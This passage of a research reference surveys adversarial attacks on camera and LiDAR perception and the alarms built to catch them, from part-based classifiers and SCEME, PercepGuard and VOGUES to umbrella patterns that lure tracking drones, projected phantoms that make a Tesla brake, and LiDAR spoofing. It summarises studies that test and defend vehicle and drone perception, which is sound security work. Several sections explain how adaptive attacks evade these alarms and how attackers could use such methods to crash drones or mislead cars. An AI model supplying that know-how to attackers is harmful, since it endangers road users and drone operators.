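| Labels each pixel with an object | 14.4 | 24.9 |
| Labels each pixel with a part | 19.4 | 27.9 |
| Adds the rules about links | 27.5 | 30.9 |
| Gives common links more weight (ROCK) | 28.2 | 31.3 |

Part labels added 5.0 percentage points on the first dataset and 3.0 on the second. The rules about links added another 8.1 and 3.0 points. The largest gain on the first dataset, 9.0 points, came from labelling pixels instead of whole images, a change that does not involve parts.

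The gain from the rules is less certain than the gain from the labels, because the rules may hinder the attack, as routing did in capsule networks. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the rules could have made ROCK look more robust than it is. This warning comes partly from ROCK's designers, since the two papers share lead and senior authors.

Some of the original tests used attacks that query the network repeatedly and need no gradients. ROCK also did better than the ordinary networks in these tests. In one on Pascal-Part-C, its accuracy was 52.3%, while theirs was at most 10.8%. But the attack in that test was weak, since it could change brightness by eight levels and PGD had cut ROCK's accuracy to 8.6% with only two. The test therefore can't show whether ROCK's rules made a stronger attack harder to find.

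Adversarial training again narrowed the difference. With changes of up to eight levels, ROCK outperformed a standard ResNet-50 by 1.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the dataset and training method. These figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of missing gradients by making every step differentiable. Their network also labels parts first, and a very small classifier then classifies the object without using the image itself. In one version, the classifier receives five numbers for each part: a confidence score, the two coordinates of its centre, and its spread in height and width. These numbers give a partial pose, with position and size but no orientation. The classifier learns how to use them and has no built-in rule that the parts must agree.

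Sitawarin and colleagues trained part-based networks to have similar or slightly higher accuracy on untouched images than ordinary networks, then attacked both with AutoAttack, which could change pixel values by up to eight levels. Under attack, the part-based network kept 24.1% accuracy on Part-ImageNet, against 7.7% for the ordinary one. The part-based network also did better on Cityscapes, where the task was to tell people from vehicles (63.0% against 52.5%), and on PASCAL-Part (29.5% against 12.6%). With another training method, its advantage under attack was less than two points on each dataset, and most of the benefit was higher accuracy on untouched images.

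A second version gave the classifier a coarse map of the parts on a four-by-four grid instead of the five numbers. It scored 19.8%, 62.5% and 29.9%, so exact centres and sizes made a clear difference on only one dataset. Because the grid also records roughly where each part is, the comparison can't separate the effect of geometry from that of part labels.

Sitawarin and colleagues found that when an attack succeeded, the network still outlined the parts correctly but gave most of them the wrong names. Many four-legged animals have a head, body, feet and tail in much the same arrangement, so if an attack renames all the parts of one animal as those of another, the arrangement can still look correct. The same problem arises with two speed-limit signs that show different numbers, because their digits sit in the same places. Telling such animals or signs apart requires checking what each part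 looks like.

A larger test suggests that part labels may help mainly during training. Li, Liu and colleagues had people mark the parts in about 100,000 ImageNet images, covering all 1,000 categories, and used a network to label the rest. They then trained a ResNet-50 to predict the parts as an extra task, but removed the part-predicting layers before testing, so the finished network classifies an image without checking its parts.

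All the networks in this comparison had adversarial training, and the attacks could change brightness by up to four levels. Under AutoAttack, the network with extra part training scored 39.1%, and the same network without it scored 38.1%. A two-stage network that classified objects from their parts, like the one by Sitawarin and colleagues, scored 38.7% despite having more than twice as many parameters. Each network classified 10,000 images, so by this reference's calculation each score has a margin of error of about one point. At this scale, judging the parts at test time brought no measurable benefit over learning from them during training. The gain from part training is clearer in the average over four attack settings, where it was 1.5 points and each average had a margin of less than half a point.

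### SIFT features inside a neural network

*SIFT-Graph* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that extracts SIFT features from an image and represents each one with 133 numbers: 128 for its descriptor, two for position, and one each for scale, orientation and the strength of the detector's response. The defence links each feature to its five nearest neighbours, and a neural network passes information along the links and condenses the result into 128 numbers. A final classifier uses these together with 128 numbers from an ordinary image network.

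SIFT-Graph feeds position, scale and orientation into a network that may or may not use them, but it does not check pose. It stores no features of known objects to match against, calculates no votes and fits no transformation.

The added features helped considerably against small pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, a PGD attack with changes of up to 0.56% of the brightness range cut the accuracy of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, to 4.1%. With SIFT-Graph, its accuracy under that attack was 41.1%. Adding SIFT-Graph lowered accuracy on untouched images only from 97.9% to 96.8%. But when the attack could change pixels by up to about 3.2% of the brightness range, close to the strength that Gu and colleagues used against capsule networks, accuracy with SIFT-Graph was just 2.8%.

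He and colleagues describe the improvement over the transformer as consistent across datasets and attack strengths, but their results contain exceptions. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the plain transformer did better under the two weakest attacks, scoring 34.7% against 29.3% in the first of these.

The paper describes no attack designed to remove or forge the SIFT features, and it doesn't explain how PGD obtained gradients through the step that finds them. The Kornia demonstration showed that an attacker can calculate such gradients, so an adaptive attack might do much more damage. He and colleagues also say that their defence works less well against attacks that visibly alter an image's structure and texture, as a patch does.

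The design would also be hard to turn into a confirmation alarm, because it combines SIFT's evidence with the neural network's before either has produced its own result.

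## Tests of consistency alarms added to camera systems

Other researchers have written separate checking programs that leave the camera's neural network unchanged and raise an alarm when its output conflicts with something else in the image or video. A confirmation alarm would work the same way.

A limited search found no published study that uses SIFT-style pose verification to flag adversarial patches. The available evidence comes from tests of alarms that check how an object relates to its surroundings, how it moves, or whether it has the right parts. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) is the most similar to pose agreement, since it checks that a detected person has a head, torso and limbs in a plausible arrangement.

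### Patches with and without the right parts

An object detector is a network that finds objects in an image and scores each one for every class it was trained to recognize, such as "person". An attacker who wants a false label only has to raise one score, and a pattern can do this without showing a head or legs. A second program that searches for body parts should then expose the false label, just as a SIFT check should expose the panda poster.

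A picture of a person provides the body parts as well as the detection score. Muller and colleagues consider an attacker who shifts the system's record of a pedestrian to one side and projects a realistic figure there. The figure's parts match the false position, but VOGUES still raises an alarm because the real pedestrian's head and limbs remain in view and do not match any person the system has reported. Muller and colleagues state that VOGUES cannot detect insertion attacks, in which there is no real pedestrian whose unmatched parts would trigger the alarm.

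A pattern might also fool the second program without depicting any parts, as happened with SIFT matching in the Kornia demonstration. Most programs that find body parts are neural networks, so an attacker can optimise a pattern against them too.

### Objects that disappear in a larger view

*We Can Always Catch You* (Liang, Li and Huang, 2021) studied patches that hide a person from YOLO, a widely used object detector. YOLO can often recognise a person from a small part of the image, such as the face or lower body, but stops detecting the person when the view expands to include the patch. This should not happen to people without a patch, since a larger view only adds evidence.

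The program divides the image into 361 blocks and starts from the block with YOLO's highest person score. It adds neighbouring blocks in steps and runs YOLO on each enlarged region. Until YOLO detects a person, the region grows towards blocks with high person scores. After that, it grows towards the most visually complex blocks, since patches tend to be complex. If YOLO detects a person in one region but not in the next, the program raises an alarm. Unlike the certified defences that also compare partial views, this method has no proof of robustness.

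The alarm detected 95 of 100 patched images and did not fire on any of 100 clean ones. Because only 100 clean images were tested, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. The alarm also detected all 20 images from a separate attack that used a printed T-shirt. Each check took about 1.5 seconds, so Liang and colleagues suggest checking only a sample of video frames.

They considered a simpler check that compares the number of faces with the number of people. They rejected it because an attacker can wear the patch on their back and face away from the camera.

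In the same paper, Liang and colleagues built an alarm that uses no geometry. It greys out the 15% of pixels that contribute most to the "person" score and runs YOLO again. This recovered 46 of 50 hidden people, but after Liang and colleagues redesigned the patches to evade the alarm, 28 of 50 did. The growing-region alarm caught 47 of the redesigned patches, but these were not designed to evade that alarm. Its 95% detection rate therefore applies to attackers who don't know about it.

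The growing-region alarm works only if part of the person stays visible. Liang and colleagues argue that a patch covering most of the body would look strange, but an umbrella can cover that much without attracting attention. The alarm would probably also miss insertion attacks, since a good picture of a person stays recognisable as the region grows.

### Objects that do not suit their surroundings

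A stop sign usually stands at a junction, often near a stop line or a crossing. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduced SCEME, an alarm based on relationships of this kind. It takes each region where the detector might find an object and relates it to other regions of the same object, to other objects, to the background and to the whole scene. The result is a list of numbers called a context profile.

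For each class, a separate network learns to compress and restore the profiles of genuine examples. If a sticker makes the detector label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, SCEME sends the sign's profile to the speed-limit network. That network has learned from different surroundings, so it should restore the profile badly, and a large error raises the alarm.

Li and colleagues tested SCEME on 1,000 altered stop signs that the detector had mislabelled. They compared it with feature squeezing, which reduces an image's colours, smooths it, and checks whether the network's output changes. Feature squeezing uses neither context nor geometry. The table shows the percentage of altered signs that each method detected.

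| False alarm rate | Feature squeezing | SCEME without explicit relationships | Full SCEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 33 | 54 |
| 1% | 0 | 64 | 74 |
| 5% | 3 | 83 | 89 |
| 10% | 8 | 91 | 93 |

The relationships helped most when false alarms had to be rare. At a 10% false alarm rate, they added only two percentage points, partly because the detector's description of a region already uses information from much of the surrounding image.

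These false alarm rates are for single regions, and an image contains many. If an image had 50 regions that erred independently, a rate of 0.1% per region would cause a false alarm in about one image in 20. The alterations were digital, even those that imitated stickers.

A year later, a group that included several of SCEME's designers defeated it. In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) first alter an image until the detector gives the wrong label. They then calculate a context profile that SCEME would accept for that label and alter the image further to produce that profile. In one example, the attack made the detector label a car as a television and part of the car park as a table. In another, the detector labelled a car as a bicycle and reported a person on top of it.

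Yin and colleagues set SCEME's threshold so that 10% of clean images would cause a false alarm, which favours the defence. PASCAL VOC and COCO are standard collections of everyday photographs. The table shows the percentage of all attempts that both fooled the detector and passed SCEME, calculated from the two rates in the paper.

| Attack | VOC, ordinary | VOC, adaptive | COCO, ordinary | COCO, adaptive |
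|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration | 19 | 80 | 11 | 73 |
| Hiding | 30 | 86 | 11 | 69 |
| Insertion | 39 | 66 | 15 | 57 |

When the attackers designed the attack on their own copies of the networks, trained on different photographs, instead of on the actual networks, it still had success rates of 81%, 74% and 66% on VOC.

A sticker gives an attacker less freedom than the adaptive attack, which made small changes across the whole image. When Yin and colleagues confined the changes to the target object, the attack's success rate on VOC fell from 80% to 59% for alteration and from 66% to 33% for insertion, but only from 86% to 79% for hiding. Success also tended to fall as the number of objects in the scene rose. Context may therefore still hinder an attacker who can change only one object in a busy street, particularly if they want to add an object that isn't there.

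### Objects that move in the wrong way

*That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, describes PercepGuard, a 2023 alarm that uses video for evidence a single image lacks. Its input comes from a tracker, a program that follows an object from frame to frame and draws a box around it each time. PercepGuard uses only the position, height and width of these boxes. A network predicts the object's class from the sequence of boxes, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label. It needs about five frames, or a sixth of a second at 30 frames per second. In effect, it checks the pose of the whole object over time and ignores the parts.

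On real driving videos, PercepGuard raised false alarms for 5% of objects. Man and colleagues then added digital patches that made the detector label a car as a person. An adaptive attacker also had to make the car's bounding boxes change like a person's. This is easiest when two cars travel at the same speed, because the car in front hardly moves in the image. The attacker then only needs to make its box tall and narrow to resemble the box of a pedestrian seen from a stationary car.

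Adding the camera car's own speed exposes this trick, since no pedestrian keeps pace with a car at 30 miles per hour. Man and colleagues used a driving simulator to test an extended version that used the car's own speed and the object's relative speed, which lidar or radar can supply. The table gives percentages for patches 60 pixels wide in images 416 pixels wide.

| Attack | Data | Labels changed | Changed labels detected | Attacks that succeeded undetected |
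|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | Real video | 92.9 | 100 | 0 |
| Adaptive patch | Real video | 87.6 | 85.7 | 12.6 |
| Adaptive patch, PercepGuard uses speeds | Simulation | 88.8 | 99.4 | 0.6 |
| Same, with false lidar data | Simulation | 89.9 | 97.9 | 1.9 |
| Same, with false car speed | Simulation | 90.5 | 85.3 | 13.3 |
| Same, with both false | Simulation | 90.9 | 72.7 | 24.8 |

The rise from 85.7% to 99.4% can't be attributed to speed alone, because the two tests used different data. The simulator results are better evidence of speed's effect. In the simulator, falsifying the car's speed reduced detection by 14 percentage points, while falsifying the lidar data reduced it by less than two. A printed patch doesn't affect a wheel-speed sensor, and according to Man and colleagues, attacking the sensor requires getting within a few centimetres of the car.

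PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 physical attacks that used a screen or projector on a moving vehicle, including adaptive attacks. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

Movement is much less useful for telling road signs apart. A stop sign and a speed-limit sign at the same spot would move through the camera's view in the same way, and the simulator data puts all signs in a single class. PercepGuard would therefore not detect a sticker that makes the camera system mistake one sign for the other.

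### Comparing an object with its parts

VOGUES adds the missing check on parts. It works in five steps:

1. A neural network marks key points on each visible object, such as a person's head and limbs or a car's wheels and bumpers.
2. The program draws the smallest box that contains each set of key points.
3. It compares this box with the boxes from the tracker, dividing the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. The result must be at least 0.5.
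4. It pairs every tracked object with one set of parts of the same class, and raises an alarm if anything is left over.
5. If all the pairs fit, a second network predicts how the key points should move from frame to frame, and the program raises an alarm if their actual movement is implausible.

The third step is about as tolerant as SIFT. A box with the right centre and shape can be up to 41% too large in each direction, which happens to equal Lowe's 1999 limit on scale. But VOGUES compares a box around all the parts with a box around the object, instead of taking a vote from each part, so the parts could be in any order inside the box and still pass. Their arrangement affects only the networks in the first and last steps.

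Muller and colleagues tested VOGUES on attacks that moved a tracker's box, hid an object or changed its label. In digital tests, it detected 99.49% of attacks involving pedestrians and all attacks involving vehicles. The detection rate did not depend on the type of attack, which suggests that changes aimed at the tracker or detector left the key points intact. In physical trials with a projector or a screen, it detected 95 of 101 attacks. The six it missed involved vehicles, typically distant ones in the dark.

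False alarms occurred in 1.78% of driving samples and 2.98% of surveillance samples. The paper also gives an overall rate of 3.29%, which is impossible if the other two are correct. Weighting the driving and surveillance rates by their number of samples gives 2.35%.

Most false alarms came from errors in finding the parts, such as two sets of key points for one person.

Muller and colleagues also compared four alarms on attacks that made a detector label stop signs as pedestrians. One of the alarms, KEMLP, checks rules about a sign's properties, such as its shape.

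| Alarm | What it checks | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOGUES | Parts | 98.48% | 1.78% |
| PercepGuard | Movement and box shape | 99% | 5% |
| SCEME | Context | 81.67% | 8.33% |
| KEMLP | Rules about known properties | 93.75% | 0% |

False alarms matter a lot when attacks are rare. By this reference's calculation, if one object in 10,000 were under attack, VOGUES would raise about 180 false alarms for each attack it detected, and PercepGuard about 500. Muller and colleagues suggest that a car respond to a single alarm by driving more cautiously and hand control to a person only after several alarms in a row.

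The test also favoured VOGUES, because a stop sign has no limbs. To extend VOGUES to traffic signs, Muller and colleagues propose using the corners of a sign's outline as parts. Signs of the same shape would have the same corners, so the check could not tell one speed limit from another.

### Adaptive attacks on the parts check

An adaptive attacker has to move the key points along with the tracker's box. In tests by Muller and colleagues, an attacker who could change pixels without limit always succeeded. When VOGUES checked only the boxes, the attack needed changes about 22% stronger than those in an ordinary attack. Some of the resulting poses had missing joints and stretched limbs but passed because they filled the right box. With the movement network switched on, the attack needed changes 49.9% stronger. The paper's abstract reports a 30-fold increase, which its detailed results do not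 support.

Muller and colleagues next simulated attacks that changed only surfaces a projector could reach, with no limit on the projector's brightness. The attack's success rate fell by only 15%. In real trials with limited brightness, VOGUES detected every adaptive attack that had fooled the tracker or detector. The researchers estimate that a bright enough projector would cost about $13,000 in dim conditions and $375,000 in daylight.

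So the physical result depends heavily on the cost of light. That cost doesn't apply to a printed pattern, which daylight illuminates for free.

### An umbrella designed to pass three alarms

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, attacked camera drones that follow a person, using a pattern printed on an umbrella. Such a drone usually has no direct measurement of its distance from the person. It keeps the tracker's box the same size, because the apparent size of an object is

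p = f · s / d

where f is the camera's focal length, s is the object's real size and d is its distance. The pattern makes the tracker draw its box around a small area inside the umbrella. The drone responds as if the person had moved away, and flies closer. If the box is half as tall as the person originally appeared, the drone should stop at half the original distance.

This alteration attack changes apparent size, one of the quantities in a SIFT pose. A check that compares the box with the true size of the person's body should expose the attack if the body is visible.

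Xie and colleagues made one set of patterns without considering the alarms and another set to avoid triggering them. To pass PercepGuard, the pattern had to give the box a person's proportions. To pass VOGUES, it also had to fool an object detector and make the network that finds key points output the pose the person held before opening the umbrella. The team tested four trackers on videos with the patterns added digitally. The table shows how often each alarm went off, in percent.

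| Tracker | PercepGuard, ordinary attack | PercepGuard, adaptive attack | VOGUES, plain umbrella | VOGUES, ordinary attack | VOGUES, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 78.0 | 2.2 | 51.6 | 93.7 | 32.4 |
| SiamRPN, AlexNet version | 41.2 | 4.9 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 77.9 |
| SiamRPN, ResNet version | 55.2 | 0.0 | 73.0 | 91.4 | 54.4 |
| SiamRPN, MobileNet version | 68.2 | 4.2 | 65.1 | 80.8 | 44.8 |
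| Average | 60.7 | 2.8 | 66.3 | 88.8 | 52.4 |

With no umbrella, PercepGuard's false alarm rate was 0.7%, so it raised almost no alarms under the adaptive attack. However, Xie and colleagues used the version that receives only the boxes, without the speed data that had helped in the driving simulator. Speed data might help less against this attack, because they designed it to shrink the box gradually, as if the person were moving away at a believable pace.

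VOGUES was harder to evade and still went off in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a person without an umbrella. Xie and colleagues attribute the remaining alarms to the object detector, which no single pattern could fool in every frame and video. They nevertheless count the attack as a success because a plain umbrella set off the alarm 66.3% of the time. A drone would have to ignore these alarms to be useful around umbrellas, and it would then usually miss the attack.

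That argument is sound for this setting, but it shows a different weakness from PercepGuard's. The adaptive pattern made PercepGuard accept the false box as a person's. With VOGUES, much of the attacker's advantage came from an ordinary object hiding body parts. A SIFT alarm would have the same problem with a stop sign partly hidden by a branch.

The VOGUES figures also come from an adapted copy. The designers of VOGUES had not released the network that checks movement, so Xie and colleagues trained a replacement. To suit a tracker that follows one person, they also compared the tracker's box with one from an object detector, whereas the original VOGUES uses a box drawn around the key points. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the original matching of objects to parts than about VOGUES's general approach.

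The third alarm, VisionGuard, monitors the vehicle's own movement. It predicts the vehicle's next speed from its recent motion and fires when the prediction is too far off. In a simulated flight, VisionGuard missed the attack at every threshold that Xie and colleagues tried, including some at which normal tracking set off the alarm. They explain that VisionGuard relies on attacks causing erratic detections, but a tracker is designed to produce smooth output. This evidence is thin because they trained VisionGuard on one flight and tested it on one attack and one normal flight, each about 13 seconds long.

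Xie and colleagues trace all three results to a shared design. Each alarm compares the main network's output with a second estimate made from the same image, which the attacker controls. An attacker who knows the second model can take it into account when designing the pattern. Neither the boxes nor the key points are independent channels in the sense used here.

Designing patterns to pass the alarms made them little or no less effective against the trackers. Xie and colleagues scored each pattern by how often it shrank the tracker's box, averaged over a range of thresholds. Across the four trackers, the average score was 54% for patterns that ignored the alarms, 57% for those designed to pass PercepGuard and 48% for those designed to pass VOGUES. A printed photograph of the person scored 36%, so the most effective patterns did not work merely by looking like the person.

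Printed umbrellas also worked against real commercial drones, though Xie and colleagues did not use the alarm-evading patterns in these tests. An umbrella drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro from 12 metres to within 9 metres in six of ten flights and to within 6 metres in three, but never caused a crash. Two lighter drones, which normally follow at about 2 metres, crashed in six and eight of their ten flights.

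Only one umbrella fooled all three commercial drones, and its pattern resembled a standing person. Xie and colleagues had designed the pattern for MixFormer, without access to the drones' software. It also transferred best between the trackers in their digital tests. An attacker who doesn't know which network a camera uses may therefore do better with a pattern that looks like the object. Such a pattern is also the most likely to contain the parts that an alarm checks for.

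## Physical trials: projected images, false laser returns and combined sensors

The most successful umbrella in the drone trials looked like a standing person. An attacker can imitate an object more closely by showing the camera an exact picture of it. The picture has all the object's features in the right arrangement, so it passes a pose agreement check. It may pass more easily than the object itself, because SIFT fits a transformation meant for flat pictures.

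Suppose a stored photograph shows the front of a car from 20 metres away. The car is two metres wide, and its wing mirrors are at its edges, 1.5 metres behind the number plate. When the same car is five metres away, the plate looks four times as large as in the photograph, but the mirrors look only 3.3 times as far apart. A pose fitted to the features around the plate therefore misplaces each mirror by about 8% of the car's width. A full-size poster of the photograph has no such error, because everything on it grows by the same factor. By this reference's calculation, both the car and the poster are within Lowe's limit of 20%. If a designer tightened the limit to 5% to make forgery harder, the program would reject the real mirrors and still accept the printed ones.

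### Phantoms on the road

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested projected and displayed pictures, which they call phantoms, on two commercial driver-assistance systems. They projected a pedestrian onto a closed road ahead of a Tesla Model X travelling at 18 miles per hour, and the car braked to 14. In another trial, a television screen standing in the road played an advertisement in which a stop sign appeared in one corner for half a second. The approaching Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. The other system, a Mobileye 630, issued a false notification when they projected a road sign.

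They also projected stop signs onto a white screen two metres in front of the Tesla to find out how briefly a phantom could appear and still be recognised. The car recognised every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. The road trials are demonstrations and don't give a success rate, but they used moving commercial cars, which is rare in this field.

The Tesla braked for the projected pedestrian even though there was no solid pedestrian for its radar and ultrasonic sensors to detect. A designer may prefer this behaviour, because a car that ignored every pedestrian its radar missed would sometimes hit a real one.

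*bAdvertisement* (2022) describes phantoms that need no projector or screen because an attacker adds them to an advertisement at the printing house. It also shows an object detector labelling the people on a billboard as pedestrians.

As a defence, Nassi and colleagues built GhostBusters, which uses only camera images. Four small neural networks each judge one aspect of a detected road sign, and a fifth combines their results:

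- *Context.* The network receives the surroundings with the sign masked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- *Surface.* It checks the sign's colours and texture for signs of projection, such as bricks or leaves showing through.
- *Light.* It checks the brightness, since a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one.
- *Depth.* It uses the way the image shifts between frames as the car moves.

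GhostBusters detected 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms, while a single network trained for the same task detected 97.6%. The team set the threshold to produce no false alarms, which makes that result less impressive. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.06%.

The team also tried eight attacks that used full knowledge of the networks. The combined system was much more accurate under these attacks than any of the four networks alone. However, the real signs came from drives at night, and the phantoms were all projections. A printed sign gives off no light and has a smooth surface, so the light and surface networks would probably help little in detecting a fake one.

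### Telling a flat copy from a solid object

A program can test whether a supposed pedestrian is flat by comparing two views from different places. If a single homography maps all the pedestrian's features from one view to the other, the pedestrian is flat. On a real person, an outstretched hand and the chest behind it shift by different amounts between the views.

With two cameras a distance b apart, a point at distance Z appears at positions that differ by f · b / Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. For two points on the same object, one of them h metres behind the other, these shifts differ by

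f · b · h / (Z · (Z + h))

When two cameras with a focal length of 1,200 pixels are 30 centimetres apart, two points 30 centimetres apart in depth shift between the images by amounts that differ by about one pixel at 10 metres but only 0.12 pixels at 30 metres. This reference's own figures, given here, suggest that the test works only at short range. A moving car can compare views from much farther apart, but driving straight ahead barely shifts the features near the centre of the image, where an obstacle in the car's path usually appears.

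Comparing an object with its background is easier. A real pedestrian usually stands well in front of the nearest wall, while a picture on the wall is as far away as the wall. A laser scan of the pedestrian that Nassi's team projected would have shown only bare road.

*PHANTOM* (2025) studies anamorphic images, which are distorted so that they look right only from one viewpoint. In a driving simulator, the images deceived object detectors in every sunny or cloudy test at a range of 7 to 8 metres. A second viewpoint should expose the distortion, but even at 20 miles per hour a car covers 8 metres in 0.9 seconds, which leaves little time to brake or to cancel a mistaken stop.

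Flatness can't distinguish a false road sign from a real one, because both are flat. Nassi's team acknowledges this limit of its depth network and relies on the other three networks for signs. A depth measurement can still expose a sign projected onto a wall or shown in the corner of a billboard, because there is a gap between a real sign and whatever is behind it. It can't expose a full-size picture printed on a metal plate and mounted on a pole. *Ghost Attack* (2026) compares the road trials with attacks on face recognition, which has the same weakness when it lacks depth sensing. Depth is more useful for faces, since a real face isn't flat.

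### How a laser sensor measures distance

A LiDAR fires short laser pulses in many directions and times their echoes. Light travels to the object and back, so the distance is

d = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between firing and return. An echo from 10 metres away takes about 67 nanoseconds, and an error of one nanosecond changes the result by 15 centimetres. The measured points form a point cloud, in which a neural network looks for cars and people.

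A basic LiDAR receiver can't distinguish the echo of its own pulse from someone else's pulse at the same wavelength. An attacker who synchronizes a pulse with the LiDAR's firing can therefore create a point where there is no object. The delay between the LiDAR's firing and the arrival of the attacker's pulse determines the point's distance.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, could reliably add up to 200 false points to a lidar scan, spread over 10 degrees horizontally. A real car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000 points and spans about 15 degrees. Even so, 60 false points were enough to make three networks report a car in most tests.

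To find out why, Sun's team took recordings of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 cars more than 30 metres away, which return few points. They moved each car's points to just in front of the vehicle, with nothing in between. All three networks still detected every car. The networks had learned to recognise a car from a fragment, but they had not learned that a car this close shows only a fragment when something is hiding the rest of it.

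### Checking for empty space

A LiDAR pulse that returns from a wall shows that the path to the wall is clear. If many pulses pass through the space where a car should be, the car can't be solid. LiDAR can therefore provide evidence that an object is absent, which feature matching can't.

Sun and colleagues used this evidence in a defence called CARLO, which examines the box that the network has drawn around a supposed car. It calculates two ratios:

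f = empty cells in the box / all cells in the box

g = points behind the box / all points in the same direction

The cells are cubes 25 centimetres wide, and a cell counts as empty if a pulse passed through it. Calculating f takes about 100 milliseconds per car, while calculating g takes about 5. CARLO uses g to decide the clear cases and calculates f only for the rest, which reduces the average to 8.5 milliseconds.

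Suppose a real car would return 2,000 points, and an attacker supplies 200 false ones instead. If the remaining 1,800 pulses all hit something behind the box, g is 0.9. A real car blocks most pulses, so its g is much lower. With 1,500 false points, g would fall to 0.25.

CARLO reduced the attack's average success rate from about 80% to 5.5%. When the attack used the full 200 points, the rate fell from over 95% to below 9.5%. At least 99.5% of the cars that CARLO rejected were fake, and the real ones it rejected were all at least 40 metres away.

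Nearly all of these tests added false points digitally to KITTI, a standard set of recordings from real drives, and placed the fake car 5 to 8 metres ahead. Sun's team produced only two of the patterns with a real laser, in a laboratory, and none of the trials aimed a laser at a moving car. The two laser-produced patterns fooled the three unprotected networks in 75% to 98% of cases when added to the recordings.

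The team also tried an adaptive attack that shrank the network's box to leave less empty space inside it. The attack failed, although it could only move the false points as a group. Sun's team expects CARLO to fail if an attacker can add about 1,500 points. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, describes a device that can add thousands.

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, rebuilt CARLO and found two further weaknesses. CARLO barely reduced the attack's success when the fake car was 30 metres away, because a distant car covers few laser directions and real distant cars also produce sparse data. An attacker could also make CARLO reject a real car by placing false points behind it, which raised g. With up to 200 false points, this hid more than 40% of cars at 50 metres. Damaging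 a stop sign's lettering can similarly make a SIFT alarm reject a real sign.

*Shadow-Catcher* (2020) describes a related test. A solid object blocks the laser and leaves a shadow behind it that contains no points, so an object without a proper shadow is suspect. The test can miss a fake object placed in an area that already had no points. When Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt Shadow-Catcher, it performed worse than originally reported. They explain that the original evaluation used objects' true positions, which a car doesn't have, and settings tuned on the test data.

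### What changed with newer sensors

CARLO and the tests by Hallyburton's team both relied on the same LiDAR model, the Velodyne VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models. Using better equipment, the researchers confirmed on the VLP-16 several abilities that earlier studies had only assumed attackers had. These assumptions did not hold for the other eight sensors, all newer.

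Newer sensors may fire at slightly random times, so an attacker can't predict the next pulse. Some also give their pulses a pattern, called a fingerprint, and reject echoes that lack it. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* reports that these features were effective against fake objects, but that attacks that hide real objects worked on both old and new models. A hiding attack doesn't need to match the sensor's timing. In preliminary tests on newer sensors, one such attack removed more than 72% of the points in an area 10 metres square.

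So the attack that CARLO was built to stop has become harder to carry out. The remaining attack produces no reported car for CARLO to examine. A confirmation alarm likewise has nothing to check when a stop sign is hidden.

Attackers can also jam a LiDAR by flooding its receiver with pulses at a much higher rate than the LiDAR emits. This turns the point cloud into near-random noise, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026). The false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud, and existing countermeasures don't prevent failures such as missing a pedestrian. But *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that an abrupt change in point density typically reveals jamming. A car might therefore detect that its LiDAR is unreliable and slow down, even though it can't tell what is ahead.

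Movement is still an obstacle for attackers. A laser has to hit a small receiver on a passing car, and *WIP* (2024), a conference report on cars at cruising speed, describes aiming accurately from the roadside as a significant technical challenge.

False laser points can also corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position. A LiDAR mapping program uses scan matching, which compares each scan with earlier ones to find the movement that aligns them best. This is a form of pose agreement that uses measured points instead of image features. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that arranges false points to favour a wrong alignment. It succeeded much more often than earlier attacks in cities and indoor spaces, where plenty of real structure had often protected the program.

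Nagata's team compares the result with readings from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and don't receive laser light. The team reports that this defence detected the attacks accurately and reduced the error in position. The inertial sensors provide an independent check, at least against an attacker who has only a laser.

### When a camera and a LiDAR agree on a false distance

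Many self-driving systems combine a camera with a LiDAR, a design known as sensor fusion. Each measures things that the other can't.

| Quantity | One camera | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the object | Measures it | Measures it |
| Distance | Estimates it from an assumed size | Measures it |
| Real size | Estimates it from an assumed distance | Measures it if enough points return |
| Rotation of a flat sign about its centre | Measures it | Detects it only from the outline |
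| Lettering and colour | Records them | Largely misses them |

Hallyburton and colleagues first added fake cars to the LiDAR data without regard to the camera image. Attack success rates were generally below 5% against three of the four fusion programs. The fourth was vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

They then designed an attack that exploits the camera's inability to measure distance. A point at (X, Y, Z), where Z is its distance ahead, appears in the image at

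(f · X / Z, f · Y / Z)

Doubling a point's X, Y and Z coordinates, measured from the camera, leaves both image coordinates unchanged, so every point along a line of sight lands on the same pixel. The lines of sight through the camera's box around a real car form a frustum, a pyramid with its top cut off. False laser points anywhere in the frustum line up with the car in the image, and the fusion program can attribute them to the car.

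In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 points. The attack added 20 false points about seven metres behind it, in no particular pattern. The fusion program then reported the car at the false position instead of the real one. This is an alteration attack on distance, a part of the pose that the camera alone can't check.

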